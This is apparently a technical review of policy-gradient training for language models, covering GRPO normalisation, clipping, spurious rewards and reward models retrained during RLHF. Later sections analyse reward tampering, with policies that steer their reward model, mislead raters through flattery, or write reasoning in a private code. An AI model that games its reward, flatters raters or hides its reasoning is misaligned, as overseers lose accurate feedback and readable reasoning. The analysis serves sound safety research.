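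Kaddour argues that scores should be standardised because (1, 0, −1) and (100, 0, −100) express the same ranking and should lead to the same update. This is a good reason when the scores come from different tasks in arbitrary units, but score differences are meaningful in a reward model fitted to comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.05 predicts that the higher-scoring response will be preferred 51% of the time, while a difference of 2 predicts 88%. Dividing each prompt's scores by their spread therefore treats a near tie as a clear preference.

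The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. Dividing every reward by the standard deviation of the whole batch also preserves the 40-to-1 ratio between the two prompts, but the effective β varies from batch to batch. A third option is to enlarge the small constant that GRPO implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.5, the ratio is about 9 to 1. Davis and Recht show that, for binary rewards, a larger constant also brings the objective closer to plain p.

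### Dividing by length

The original GRPO loss also divides each output's loss by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers have the same negative advantage, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, the loss penalises each token in the longer answer a tenth as much. Among correct answers with the same positive advantage, it reinforces each token in the shorter ones more strongly.

With a fixed baseline b and no division by the standard deviation, the average update is the gradient of E[(R − b)/|y|], where |y| is the output's length. The baseline has therefore stopped being neutral. At b = 0.5, the four kinds of output rank as follows:

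| Output | (R − b)/length |
|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 0.0050 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.0005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0050 |

A policy that can solve the prompt still does best by giving short, correct answers, but on a prompt it cannot solve reliably, it can improve this objective by making its wrong answers longer. Outputs that grow longer late in a run may therefore be due to the loss function rather than more careful reasoning. Dr. GRPO addresses this bias too. Dividing every output's summed loss by the same constant, such as the maximum length, removes the bias. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) writes GRPO's objective as a sum over tokens with no division by length, so papers that name the same algorithm may be using different objectives.

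### Which gradients PPO's clip removes

PPO and GRPO compute the importance ratio ρ = π_θ/π_old for each token, where π_old is again the policy that produced the samples. With advantage A and a clip range ε, the objective for that token is

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where clip replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. Once the minimum selects the clipped expression at a limit, the expression is a constant and its gradient is zero. For ε = 0.2, the result is as follows:

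| Advantage | ρ below 0.8 | ρ from 0.8 to 1.2 | ρ above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Full gradient | Full gradient | Zero |
| Negative | Zero | Full gradient | Full gradient |

The clip stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved far enough in that direction, but it never blocks a move back. On the first update after sampling, every probability ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect. With small enough steps, the ratios stay inside the clipping range, so Vojnovic and Yun leave the clip out when they derive GRPO's stationary policies.

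The clip can still bias the average update when ratios fall outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. If the rewards are random, so that positive and negative advantages are equally likely at any ratio, the exact gradient averages to zero. With the clip, only negative advantages contribute to the gradient above 1.2, where they lower the token's probability, and only positive advantages contribute below 0.8, where they raise it. The clip therefore pulls the policy back towards π_old on average.

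This pull affects common and rare tokens differently. A token with an old probability of 0.9 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, because that would require a probability of 1.08, so the clip can only raise it. A token with an old probability of 0.05 reaches the upper limit at 0.06, and from there the clip pushes it down. Over many batches, this could favour outputs the policy already produced often.

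### Random rewards that raised test scores

This asymmetry became the leading explanation for a strange result. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models with GRPO on mathematics problems and replaced the correct rewards with uninformative or wrong ones. After 300 steps, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, had risen from 49.4% by these amounts:

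| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Agreement with a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random, 1 half of the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Most of the models from other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, gained nothing from the uninformative rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to models writing Python code while reasoning, without running it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the rest. The share of answers containing code rose to 95.6% during training with random rewards.

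To test whether clipping caused the steady rise in accuracy and code use, the paper removed the clip in three ways, two of which allowed only one update per batch. None of these runs reproduced the steady rise within 650 steps. However, unclipped runs with other random seeds varied widely, and some improved by chance. The paper's first version left the mechanism open, but the February 2026 revision attributes the rise to clipping bias.

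Chen and colleagues dispute it. They trained the same model with random rewards, a clip range of 0.2 and no KL penalty, and found that unclipped runs often improved while clipped runs could get worse. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens and never more than 0.2%. They calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs. Under random rewards, the unclipped part points in a new direction with each batch and averages to zero, while the correction may keep pointing the same way. If the unclipped steps are independent, their total grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the total from a steady bias grows in proportion to the number of steps. A bias 17 times smaller per step would equal the unclipped total after 17², or about 300, steps.

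Chen and colleagues' alternative explanation is also incomplete, because it does not show why random rewards should raise accuracy. They calculate how much advantage random rewards take away from correct answers, and show that this loss varies less when most of a model's answers are correct. This accounts for the smoother curves of strong models. But by their formula, correct answers lose, on average, all the advantage that accurate rewards would have given them, which leaves no net push towards correct answers.

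Chen and colleagues' experiments show that the effect is not unique to Qwen. A Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also improved under random rewards, both with and without the clip. Without it, the model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. They also found that the clip lowered the Qwen policy's entropy, a measure of the variety of its outputs, and that removing the clip raised it. Accuracy could rise in either case, so lower variety alone does not explain the gains.

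*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) rules out another explanation for the gain, that the random rewards happened to favour the right answers. It trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 on exactly the same stored outputs with the same random rewards, and the outcomes differed. The gain therefore depends on the model being trained. Training on prompts made entirely of random tokens gave little improvement, so cues about the task also seem to contribute.

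Some of the gain may have been available without training. Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15.0 points by making every answer begin with a promise to use Python. Their follow-up note, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a gain of 19.4% from an irrelevant prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that researchers who claim reinforcement learning improves reasoning should at least show that it beats ordinary prompting with worked examples. The two sets of clipping experiments also used different prompts, which could be one reason their results disagree.

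The role of clipping in these gains is therefore unsettled. The result matters for learned rewards because dividing by a tiny standard deviation can make a prompt's rewards almost unrelated to quality. Training on those prompts may then change the model in ways that depend more on its earlier behaviour than on the reward model. A higher test score from one model family is weak evidence that the models learned anything from the reward.

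### Ratios for tokens and for whole sequences

Correcting exactly for samples from an older policy requires weighting each output by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies:

w(y) = π_θ(y)/π_old(y) = ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_T,

where T is the number of tokens. The average of w(y) · A · ∇log π_θ(y) over old samples then equals the average of A · ∇log π_θ(y) over new ones. But a product of many ratios is very noisy. If each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the weights for outputs of 1,000 tokens vary so much that 100 outputs are worth about 8 equally weighted ones. For outputs of 10,000 tokens, the correction is useless.

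PPO and GRPO therefore use only ρ_t for token t. If each ratio is written as 1 plus a small change, the product of all the token ratios is 1, plus the sum of the changes, plus products of two or more changes. An objective that adds up the token ratios keeps the sum and drops the products, so it is a first-order approximation to the exact objective. Its gradient is exact only when the two policies coincide, and the gradient's error grows in proportion to how far the policy has moved.

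The approximation is good when the log-ratios of all the tokens in an output add up to much less than 1, so the longer the output, the less each token's probability can change before the approximation becomes poor. If 100 tokens each have a ratio of 1.01, every ratio is well inside PPO's clip range. The output as a whole has become 2.7 times as likely, but the token-level update gives it a weight of 1.01.

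If training converges, the old and current policies become the same and this error disappears. Stale samples are therefore mainly a risk to stability before convergence. Kaddour's experiments with small transformers, which made several passes over each batch, show that such runs can be sensitive to the KL penalty. On a task that required reversing a seven-token sequence exactly, GRPO made errors on 14.5% of sequences with the penalty and 66.6% without it.

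Kaddour's own method, TPO, avoids overshooting by setting a target for each batch. It multiplies each sampled output's old probability by the exponential of its standardised score, rescales the results to add up to one, and trains the policy to match them. The gradient is zero once the policy matches them. TPO's error on the same task was 6.9%. But because it standardises the scores, it has the same weakness as GRPO when a reward model barely separates the outputs. In a group of two, the target multiplies the better-scoring output's odds by e², about 7.4, however small the difference in scores.

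Two widely used alternatives keep the policy-gradient form and change how the ratio enters. CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, caps the ratio and puts a stop-gradient around it:

sg[ min(ρ_t, cap) ] · A · log π_θ(y_t).

In CISPO, a token whose ratio is above the cap keeps its gradient with a limited weight, whereas PPO drops the gradient if the token's advantage is positive. Because CISPO's weight doesn't depend on the sign of the advantage, the average update under random rewards is zero, as long as the rewards are independent of the ratios. Comparing CISPO with PPO on random rewards would therefore be a useful test of the clipping explanation. The disadvantage of CISPO is that it keeps raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage, however high the ratio gets.

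The stop-gradient in CISPO is essential. Without it, the derivative below the cap is ρ_t · (1 + log π_θ(y_t)) · A · ∇log π_θ(y_t), and the factor in brackets is negative for any token with a probability below 1/e (about 0.37). At a probability of 0.05 the factor is −2, so the update would push a rewarded token's probability down, with twice the strength of the correct upward update.

GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole output, w(y)^(1/T), which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. It clips entire outputs instead of single tokens. Taking the root removes nearly all the noise, but also nearly all the correction. If an output of 1,000 tokens has become twice as likely, its exact weight is 2 and its GSPO ratio is 1.0007. The ratio therefore serves mainly as a test of whether the policy has moved too far, and its clip range has to be much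 narrower than PPO's. With a range of 0.2, such an output could become e¹⁸² times as likely before the clip had any effect. GSPO's gradient also contains a factor of 1/T, so it keeps the length bias described above.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Large runs usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Differences in numerical precision and in the order of operations give the same parameters slightly different token probabilities in the two programs. Let μ be the sampling program's distribution. The full ratio for a token then has two factors:

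π_θ/μ = (π_old/μ) · (π_θ/π_old).

Many implementations recompute π_old with the training program and use only the second factor. On the first update this factor is exactly 1, so the samples look on-policy even though they came from μ. Unlike the error from stale samples, the mismatch between μ and π_old remains after the policy stops changing, and making fewer updates per batch doesn't remove it.

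A mismatch between the sampler and the trainer can keep a gradient from fading when it should. Suppose the sampler keeps producing a bad token 1% of the time, while the trainer computes a probability close to zero for it. With on-policy samples, the gradient on the token would vanish along with its probability. Here the token keeps appearing with a negative advantage, and the trainer lowers its logit each time. As with the constant bias in the second section, no stationary policy exists and the logit falls without limit, which can damage other outputs that depend on the same parameters. The factor π_old/μ would prevent this by shrinking the weight of these samples towards zero.

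Using the sampler's probabilities as the denominator includes both factors in the ratio, but it can cause PPO to clip tokens before any update. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.08 and the trainer gives it 0.10, the ratio is 1.25 before the first update. With ε = 0.2, the upper limit is 1.2, so PPO drops the token's gradient if its advantage is positive.

It is safer to keep the two factors separate, apply the clip only to π_θ/π_old, and multiply the gradient by a capped version of π_old/μ behind a stop-gradient. Capping each token's factor limits the noise but ignores differences in how likely the earlier tokens were. A factor for the whole output accounts for those differences but has the same exploding variance as before. If the two programs' log-probabilities differ independently by 0.02 per token, the total difference over an output of 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation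 of 2, so weights of 7 or 1/7 are common. Discarding outputs with extreme factors keeps such a run stable, but removes long outputs more often than short ones, which introduces another bias towards short answers.

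## Rewards that depend on the policy's own parameters

When the reward changes with the policy's parameters θ, the exact gradient includes the term E[∇_θ R]. Most training code drops this term, even if every sample comes from the current policy. The term is non-zero in two common designs. Some developers use the policy's own network to compute the reward. Others retrain a separate reward model on the policy's outputs, so the training data affects the scores the policy later receives.

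### When the policy's own network computes the score

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, train one language model to do two tasks. The model reads a question and writes out its reasoning, then predicts the answer from the reasoning alone, without the question. The reward for reasoning c is

R(c, θ) = log π_θ(correct answer | c) − b,

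where b is the same log-probability for a frozen copy of the original model, using its own reasoning.

Each term of the exact gradient trains one of the tasks. The score-function term makes useful reasoning more likely. E[∇_θ R] is ordinary supervised learning, which raises the probability of the correct answer given the reasoning. Together they maximise the average of log π_θ(correct answer | c), a lower bound on the logarithm of the model's overall chance of answering correctly. Viteri and colleagues compared this full gradient with a version that drops E[∇_θ R]:

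| Task | Accuracy without E[∇_θ R] | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.2% | 57.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 79.3% | 79.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 46.6% | 55.5% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 40.7% | 42.3% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 81.0% | 98.0% |
| Mean | 62.0% | 66.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the addition task. The term adds 1.5 points on average over the other four tasks, and on GSM8K it lowers the score by 5.1 points.

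*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same gradient to models that grade text. The model writes its reasoning and then a one-digit score. The expected score ŷ is the average of the digits, weighted by the model's probabilities for them. The reward is −(ŷ − y*)² plus the log-probability of y*, where y* is the score in the data set. Because the probabilities come from the policy, the reward depends on θ.

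The paper attributes its gains to the combination of this reward with the two-term gradient. Its own results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model credit mainly the reward:

| Training | Correlation with the reference scores |
|---|---|
| Supervised starting point | 0.632 |
| Reward for printing the exact score | 0.641 |
| Squared error of the printed score | 0.634 |
| Policy-dependent reward, no E[∇_θ R] | 0.673 |
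| Policy-dependent reward, weight 0.01 on E[∇_θ R] | 0.679 |
| Policy-dependent reward, weight 1 on E[∇_θ R] | 0.667 |

The policy-dependent reward achieves 0.041 of the total 0.047 gain without the extra term. A reward based on the printed digit is the same whether the model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.8 or 0.9. The expected score differs between these cases, so it provides a finer signal for the reasoning.

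Zhang and colleagues describe a weight of 1 as exact, but their code changes the balance between the terms by dividing the advantages in the score-function term by their standard deviation s and leaving E[∇_θ R] as it is. Ignoring the clipping of large advantages, a weight of 1/s restores the original ratio. If the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, the right weight is 10, which is larger than every value they tested. Viteri and colleagues divide both terms by s, which keeps their ratio correct for each question.

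### A score that rises because the grader changed

In both papers the correct answer comes from a data set, so changing the grader to raise the reward also makes it more accurate. If there is no such answer to compare against, the E[∇_θ R] term can raise the score without improving the outputs.

Suppose the policy grades its own answers, giving σ(b + 1) to answer A and σ(b − 1) to answer B, where the bias b is one of the policy's parameters. Both grades always increase with b, so the gradient term that differentiates the reward keeps raising b without limit. If the policy chooses A with probability 0.2, moving b from 0 to 5 raises the average grade from 0.36 to 0.985 without changing the answers. It also shrinks the gap between the two grades from 0.46 to 0.016, so the score-function term loses almost all of its signal. A KL penalty on the answers does not restrain b, because b does not affect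 which answers the policy gives.

A stop-gradient on the grade removes the gradient that would directly train the model to grade more generously. If answering and grading share weights, updates to the answers can still shift the grades, and only a frozen copy of the grader prevents that.

Even when the reward is based on correct answers, a rising reward does not show that the reasoning improved. If the network learns to assign the correct answer a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.2 after the same reasoning, the reward rises by 0.92. That is fine if the aim is correct answers, but misleading if people are meant to read the reasoning. The network could even learn to write its reasoning in a private code that it then uses to predict the answer. Viteri and colleagues apply a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.1, to the reasoning but not to the prediction of the answer.

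As a Llama model trained, the reasoning it wrote for GSM8K also led Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and the much weaker GPT-2 to give the correct answers higher probabilities. At least part of the gain therefore came from the reasoning text itself.

### The gradient through a retrained reward model

In iterative RLHF, developers alternate between training the policy and retraining the reward model on fresh judgements of the policy's outputs, to keep the reward model accurate as those outputs change. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) derives what the standard update leaves out.

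Let φ be the reward model's parameters and L(θ, φ) its average loss on outputs from the policy, plus a regularisation term. Retraining to convergence gives φ*(θ), the minimiser of L. The policy's objective, with retraining included, is F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)), and the chain rule gives

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · dφ*/dθ.

PPO and similar algorithms compute only ∂J/∂θ. The product on the right is the parameter-steering term, and it takes four steps to work out:

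1. At the minimum, the gradient ∇_φ L(θ, φ*(θ)) is zero for every θ.
2. Differentiating this identity gives H · dφ*/dθ + ∂(∇_φ L)/∂θ = 0, where H is the Hessian of the reward model's loss.
3. θ affects L only through how often each output appears in the data. If ℓ(y) is the loss on output y, the score-function identity gives ∂(∇_φ L)/∂θ = E[ ∇_φ ℓ(y) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y)ᵀ ].
4. Solving for the derivative gives dφ*/dθ = E[ I(y) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y)ᵀ ], with I(y) = −H⁻¹ ∇_φ ℓ(y).

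I(y) is an influence function, a tool from robust statistics. It gives the rate at which the fitted parameters move when the training data contain slightly more of y. Let g = E[∇_φ r(y)] be the derivative of the policy's average score with respect to φ. The steering term is then E[ (g · I(y)) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y) ], which has the form of an ordinary policy gradient. The exact gradient of F is therefore the usual update with an *effective reward*,

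r_eff(y) = r(y) + g · I(y).

An output earns its score plus the amount by which training on it would raise the policy's average score.

If the reward model minimises ½(r(y) − U(y))², where U(y) is the label, the bonus becomes

g · I(y) = −(r(y) − U(y)) · gᵀH⁻¹∇_φ r(y).

The bonus is zero for any output whose score already matches its label. For a policy that samples among discrete outputs, the steering term therefore matters only if the reward model cannot fit the labels. When the data are pairwise comparisons, the error r − U is replaced by overconfidence, which is the predicted probability that y wins minus the true probability.

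Other researchers have treated RLHF as a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation contains the solution of another. Gauthier and colleagues compare several of these treatments. STA-RLHF, by Makar-Limanov and colleagues, also lets the policy move first and the reward model respond, but uses nested gradient steps without deriving the effective reward. PARL, by Chakraborty and colleagues, reverses the order, so the outer optimisation chooses the reward model while accounting for how the policy will respond. PARL's extra gradient term therefore adjusts the reward model and gives the policy no incentive to influence it. SAIL, by Ding and colleagues, avoids the inner problem by using the relation between a reward and its optimal policy.

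### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues use the term *alignment collapse* for the failure of standard iterative training to reach the optimum of F. The training signal does not separate true quality from reward-model error, so the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Retraining the reward model may correct that error, but by then the policy may have moved to other overrated outputs. In other cases, the policy's narrow range of outputs leaves the reward model with too little data to correct the error.

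Gauthier and colleagues' clearest theoretical example uses a linear reward model. The output y is a vector, its score is w · y, and a cost of (β/2)‖y‖² replaces the KL penalty. The best response to a given w is y = w/β. They prove that retraining then changes only the length of w, so the policy moves along its initial direction and converges to a point beyond the best one on that line.

In the linear simulation, the true utility peaks at 10, at a distance of 3.46 from the origin, and β is 0.2. Even with a perfect initial direction and no weight decay, the policy comes to rest past the peak, at 4.99, where the true utility is about 5. The reward model's score for that output is exactly right, but its slope is wrong, rising by 1.0 per unit of distance while the true utility falls by 4.6.

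The steering term completely fixes this example. If the retrained model always matches the honest label of the current output, F(y) is the true utility minus the cost, and its maximum is at 3.35. However, the proof shows only that standard training fails in this linear set-up. It does not establish that the optimum of F is better aligned in general.

In a controlled experiment, the output had ten dimensions and the true utility peaked at 10. The reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The policy drew its outputs from a narrow normal distribution, and training ran for 4,000 rounds. In each round, the policy took 15 gradient steps and the reward model trained on the last 50 outputs, five of them new. Under standard training, the policy first approached the peak and then drifted away. The penalty on large outputs is too small to explain the drift, since it moves the best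 output by only about 0.01 in each coordinate it affects.

Two simpler changes, neither of which requires altering the policy's gradient, also made standard training work. Widening the hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, as expected if the steering term depends on errors that the reward model cannot fit. Keeping the whole history of labelled outputs let the policy approach the peak, although enlarging the store from 1 to 500 outputs did not help consistently.

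### Foresighted policy optimisation

The remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose, *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), adds γ times the steering bonus to the policy's reward, where γ sets the strength. The exact bonus requires H⁻¹, which is too expensive for a large network, so the practical version makes three simplifications. It replaces H with the identity matrix, uses the current parameters φ instead of the retrained φ*, and replaces the average gradient g with ∇_φ r(y), the gradient for the output itself. With squared error, the bonus becomes

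−(r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇_φ r(y)‖².

This is the output's *self-influence*, the effect that training on y has on y's own score. Replacing g drops every effect that training on one output has on the scores of other outputs.

The formula still needs the true utility U, which is rarely available. Another version, called *lookahead*, estimates the bonus from the change in an output's score between two successive reward models. If retraining has just lowered the score, the output was probably overrated. The derivation assumes that the reward model took a gradient step on the same output, but the method applies the estimate to new outputs. With squared error, this amounts to extrapolating the recent change in the reward model.

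In the ten-dimensional experiment, FPO with the true utility converged close to the peak, and the result held over five random seeds. But this version gives the policy direct access to the true reward. Writing w = γ‖∇_φ r‖², the corrected reward is

(1 − w) · r(y) + w · U(y),

a blend of the proxy and the truth. At γ = 0.005, the proxy disappears entirely when the squared length of the gradient reaches 200. In a network of 1,441 parameters, this takes a mean squared derivative of only 0.14. Any method that mixed in the true utility might have found the peak, so the experiment does not isolate the value of foresight.

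The outputs in each round were also nearly identical, because the exploration noise fell from 0.1 to 0.001. They therefore had almost the same gradient ∇_φ r, so replacing g with each output's own gradient changes little. The gradients need not be this similar for a language model that answers thousands of different prompts.

Gauthier and colleagues also tested the assumption that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction. The assumption failed at all 81 checkpoints they examined. The simplified and inverse-Hessian versions of the correction still pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine of 0.956. This supports using the identity matrix in place of H in that experiment. However, where the loss is not convex, the inverse-Hessian formula itself does not describe how a minimum moves.

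### The language-model experiment

The text experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and ran for 500 rounds of one prompt each. In each round, the policy wrote eight candidate answers of up to 32 tokens, the method chose one, and the policy trained on it. Standard training chose the candidate with the highest reward-model score, while FPO added its correction before choosing. A frozen copy of the same Llama model supplied the preferences for retraining the reward model.

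A Qwen model then judged the trained policies' answers to all 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions:

| Comparison with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences in the correction | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead FPO | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |

FPO with true preferences chose among the candidates using information that standard training lacked, so the first comparison is unequal. Lookahead FPO had no such advantage. Its one-sided p-value is 0.029, which would be about 0.057 in a two-sided test, and counting each tie as half a win reduces its win rate to 52.5%. The test also accounts only for chance variation between questions, and each method ran with a single random seed, so the ranking could change in another run.

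The source of the preferences makes the larger gain harder to interpret. The frozen Llama model scored answers by how probable their text was under that model, not by their truth or helpfulness. The policy began as the same model, so the correction favoured outputs that the starting policy would have produced, much as a KL penalty does. Some of the gain in truthfulness may therefore have come from the policy changing less. A comparison with the untrained model would test this, but Gauthier and colleagues compare only the trained models.

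Some wins may also come from evasive answers, because the judge was told to penalize confident false claims. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, the policy trained with true preferences replied that it could not provide that information, while the standard policy gave a false figure. All three trained models scored about 49% on MMLU, so general ability did not visibly decline.

The lookahead estimate was meant to approximate the reward model's true overconfidence, and after the first 40 rounds the two had the same sign for 93% of candidates. However, the developers trained only the reward model's final layer here. That makes the loss convex, so the result is weak evidence that the estimate works for reward models in which every layer changes.

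### The case for stopping the gradient

Research on reward tampering offers a reason to leave the steering term out. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses agents that can change the process that computes their reward. If the objective counts the reward as the future process will compute it, an agent can score well by changing that process. One of the paper's remedies is to evaluate future behaviour with the current reward function. Standard iterative RLHF does something similar, because each policy update treats the current reward model as fixed.

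Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They separate the paths by which an action can affect the reward and train the agent only on the acceptable ones. For example, an assistant should earn reward by helping its user, not by changing what the user wants. In iterative RLHF, the steering term is the effect that passes through the reward model's parameters, and a stop-gradient removes that path.

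An agent can still influence something after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want the protected part of the environment to be stable against accidental changes. Alignment collapse can happen when the reward model lacks that stability. The policy distorts the retraining data as it searches for high scores, even though it has no incentive to distort them.

Selection outside the gradient can also restore the incentive. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners whose objective did not reward them for changing their future inputs. An outer loop that repeatedly copied the best-performing learners could still select those that changed their inputs to their own advantage. In iterative RLHF, a developer applies the same kind of selection when comparing several runs by their final scores, if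 each run is scored by its own retrained reward model. Scoring all the runs with one independent model avoids this.

Parts of Gauthier and colleagues' paper support the tampering argument, although they call the optimum of F self-correcting. They note that an output earns a bonus if it pushes the reward model to overrate that output. They also describe sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model towards inflated scores.

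### When steering corrects and when it manipulates

The two arguments make different assumptions about the labels and about which scores an output affects:

| | Effect on the output's own score | Effect on other outputs' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Honest labels | Penalises overrated outputs | Can reward bad outputs that make others score higher |
| Labels that the policy can sway | Rewards outputs that mislead the raters | Can reward outputs that teach the reward model a favourable standard |

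With honest labels and squared error, self-influence always lowers the reward of overrated outputs and raises the reward of underrated ones. But if the policy can sway the labels, the same formula works against the developer. Suppose a flattering answer has a true quality of 0.1 and a score of 0.2, but raters would give it 0.9. An honest label would produce a penalty of 0.1 · ‖∇_φ r‖², while the raters' label produces a bonus of 0.7 · ‖∇_φ r‖². Standard training would favour the answer strongly only after the reward model had learned to overrate it, whereas the steering term favours it before then. Lookahead FPO has the same weakness once retraining begins to raise the scores of flattering answers, because it extrapolates the increase.

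Influence across outputs can cause problems even when every label is honest. Consider a reward model with a single parameter φ, the weight on some feature of a text. Answer A has one unit of the feature and answer B has −0.5, so their scores are φ and −0.5φ. The honest labels are 1 for A and −1 for B. Fitting A's label requires φ = 1 and fitting B's requires φ = 2, so no value of φ fits both labels.

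If the policy chooses A 80% of the time, retraining with squared error gives φ = 1.06. B then scores −0.53, well above its label. Adding more B to the data moves φ towards 2, which correctly lowers B's score but also raises A's. Because most outputs are A, the average score rises. The exact steering term therefore rewards occasional bad answers, giving B a bonus of 0.19 and A a penalty of 0.05.

With a KL weight of β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses A half the time, training ends at these probabilities:

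| Reward in the update | Final probability of A |
|---|---|
| True reward | 0.88 |
| Proxy reward with the steering term dropped | 0.83 |
| Proxy reward with the exact steering term | 0.79 |
| Proxy reward with self-influence only, γ = 1 | 0.84 |

Here the exact gradient of F leads to a worse policy than the standard update, while the simplified correction leads to a slightly better one. The simplified correction replaces g with the output's own gradient, which removes the effect that rewarded B. The simplification that makes FPO practical to compute can therefore also make it safer, so a closer approximation to the exact steering term would not necessarily be better.

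Self-influence loses its guarantee when the reward model learns from comparisons. Retraining then adjusts the difference between the scores of y and a reference answer y′, and the correction for y is proportional to

−(overconfidence in y) · ∇_φ r(y) · (∇_φ r(y) − ∇_φ r(y′)).

If y has feature 1 and y′ has feature 3 in the one-parameter model, the product of the gradients is 1 · (1 − 3) = −2. An overrated y then receives a bonus, because lowering its margin over y′ requires raising φ, which raises both scores.

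A stop-gradient is the better default when people or AI judges label the outputs, since a policy can learn to mislead either. The correction with true labels is safest when the policy cannot affect the source of the labels, such as a program that runs tests. But a developer who has such labels for the policy's outputs can usually train on them directly instead. Lookahead FPO is more useful in principle because it doesn't need labels at the time of the update, but the only evidence for it so far is one small experiment.

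### Reweighting the old comparisons

A developer can also adapt the reward model to the current policy without collecting new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the original comparisons and change how much each one counts. For a pair of outputs a and b from the initial policy π_ref, the weight is

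π_θ(a) · π_θ(b) / ( π_ref(a) · π_ref(b) ).

The weighted loss has the same average as a loss on fresh pairs from the current policy. Without the weights, a reward model that cannot represent people's preferences exactly will fit them best on the outputs that the initial policy produced most often, however many comparisons it learns from. The method therefore addresses the same limited capacity that leads to alignment collapse.

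Ackermann and colleagues train in stages. After each stage they refit the reward model with new weights and make the current policy the reference for the KL penalty. In a two-dimensional example with a very small reward model, this brought the policy close to the best output, while standard PPO stalled. When a 1-billion-parameter model was trained to summarise posts, three stages raised the share of summaries that beat the human-written ones from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. A larger reward model supplied both the training labels and the judgements. The method also did better when GPT-4.1 nano supplied both, with 70.4% against 57.0%.

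The weights may explain little of this gain. Exact weights are very noisy for long texts, so the language experiments raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become a million times as likely then counts only 1.4% more than before. In a single-seed comparison on the same task, standard PPO won 59.6% of the time. Moving the KL reference while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Refitting the reward model with equal weights would show how much the weighting adds.

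The refitted reward model depends on the policy, so E[∇_θ R] is non-zero here too, and PPO drops it. Dropping it is probably the right choice because, even with fixed labels, a policy trained with the full gradient could increase its reward by shifting weight towards comparisons that lead the reward model to overrate its outputs.

Reweighting also cannot add information that the old comparisons lack. If the policy starts to produce a kind of text that never appeared in them, only new labels can correct the reward model's score for that text. Collecting new labels brings back the feedback loop, so developers who do this should keep the earlier comparisons in the training data and check that the reward model is large enough to fit both the old and new comparisons.

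## Testing a gradient estimator and reading a failed run

Most of the biases described so far would show up in four tests that take far less compute than a training run. Two use toy problems and finish in minutes on a laptop. The other two need the real model and thousands of sampled outputs, so it makes sense to run the toy tests first.

### Enumerating a tiny model

For a small enough model, a computer can list every possible output and calculate the exact gradient. Shah and colleagues built such a model to check KL estimators. It generates binary tokens, each of which is 1 with probability σ(a + b · c), where c is the number of 1s so far. The policy and the reference each have their own values of a and b. There are only 1,024 possible sequences of ten tokens, so summing over all of them is easy. Shah and colleagues drew 200 batches of 1,000 sequences, computed each estimator's gradient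 on every batch and compared the averages with the exact gradient. The bias was low for k1 in the reward and largest for k3 in the reward.

Two tokens are enough to expose most of the errors. If the policy has a = 0 and b = 1, and both of the reference's parameters are 0, the average gradients of the KL penalty are as follows:

| Estimator and placement | Gradient in a | Gradient in b |
|---|---|---|
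| Exact reverse KL | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
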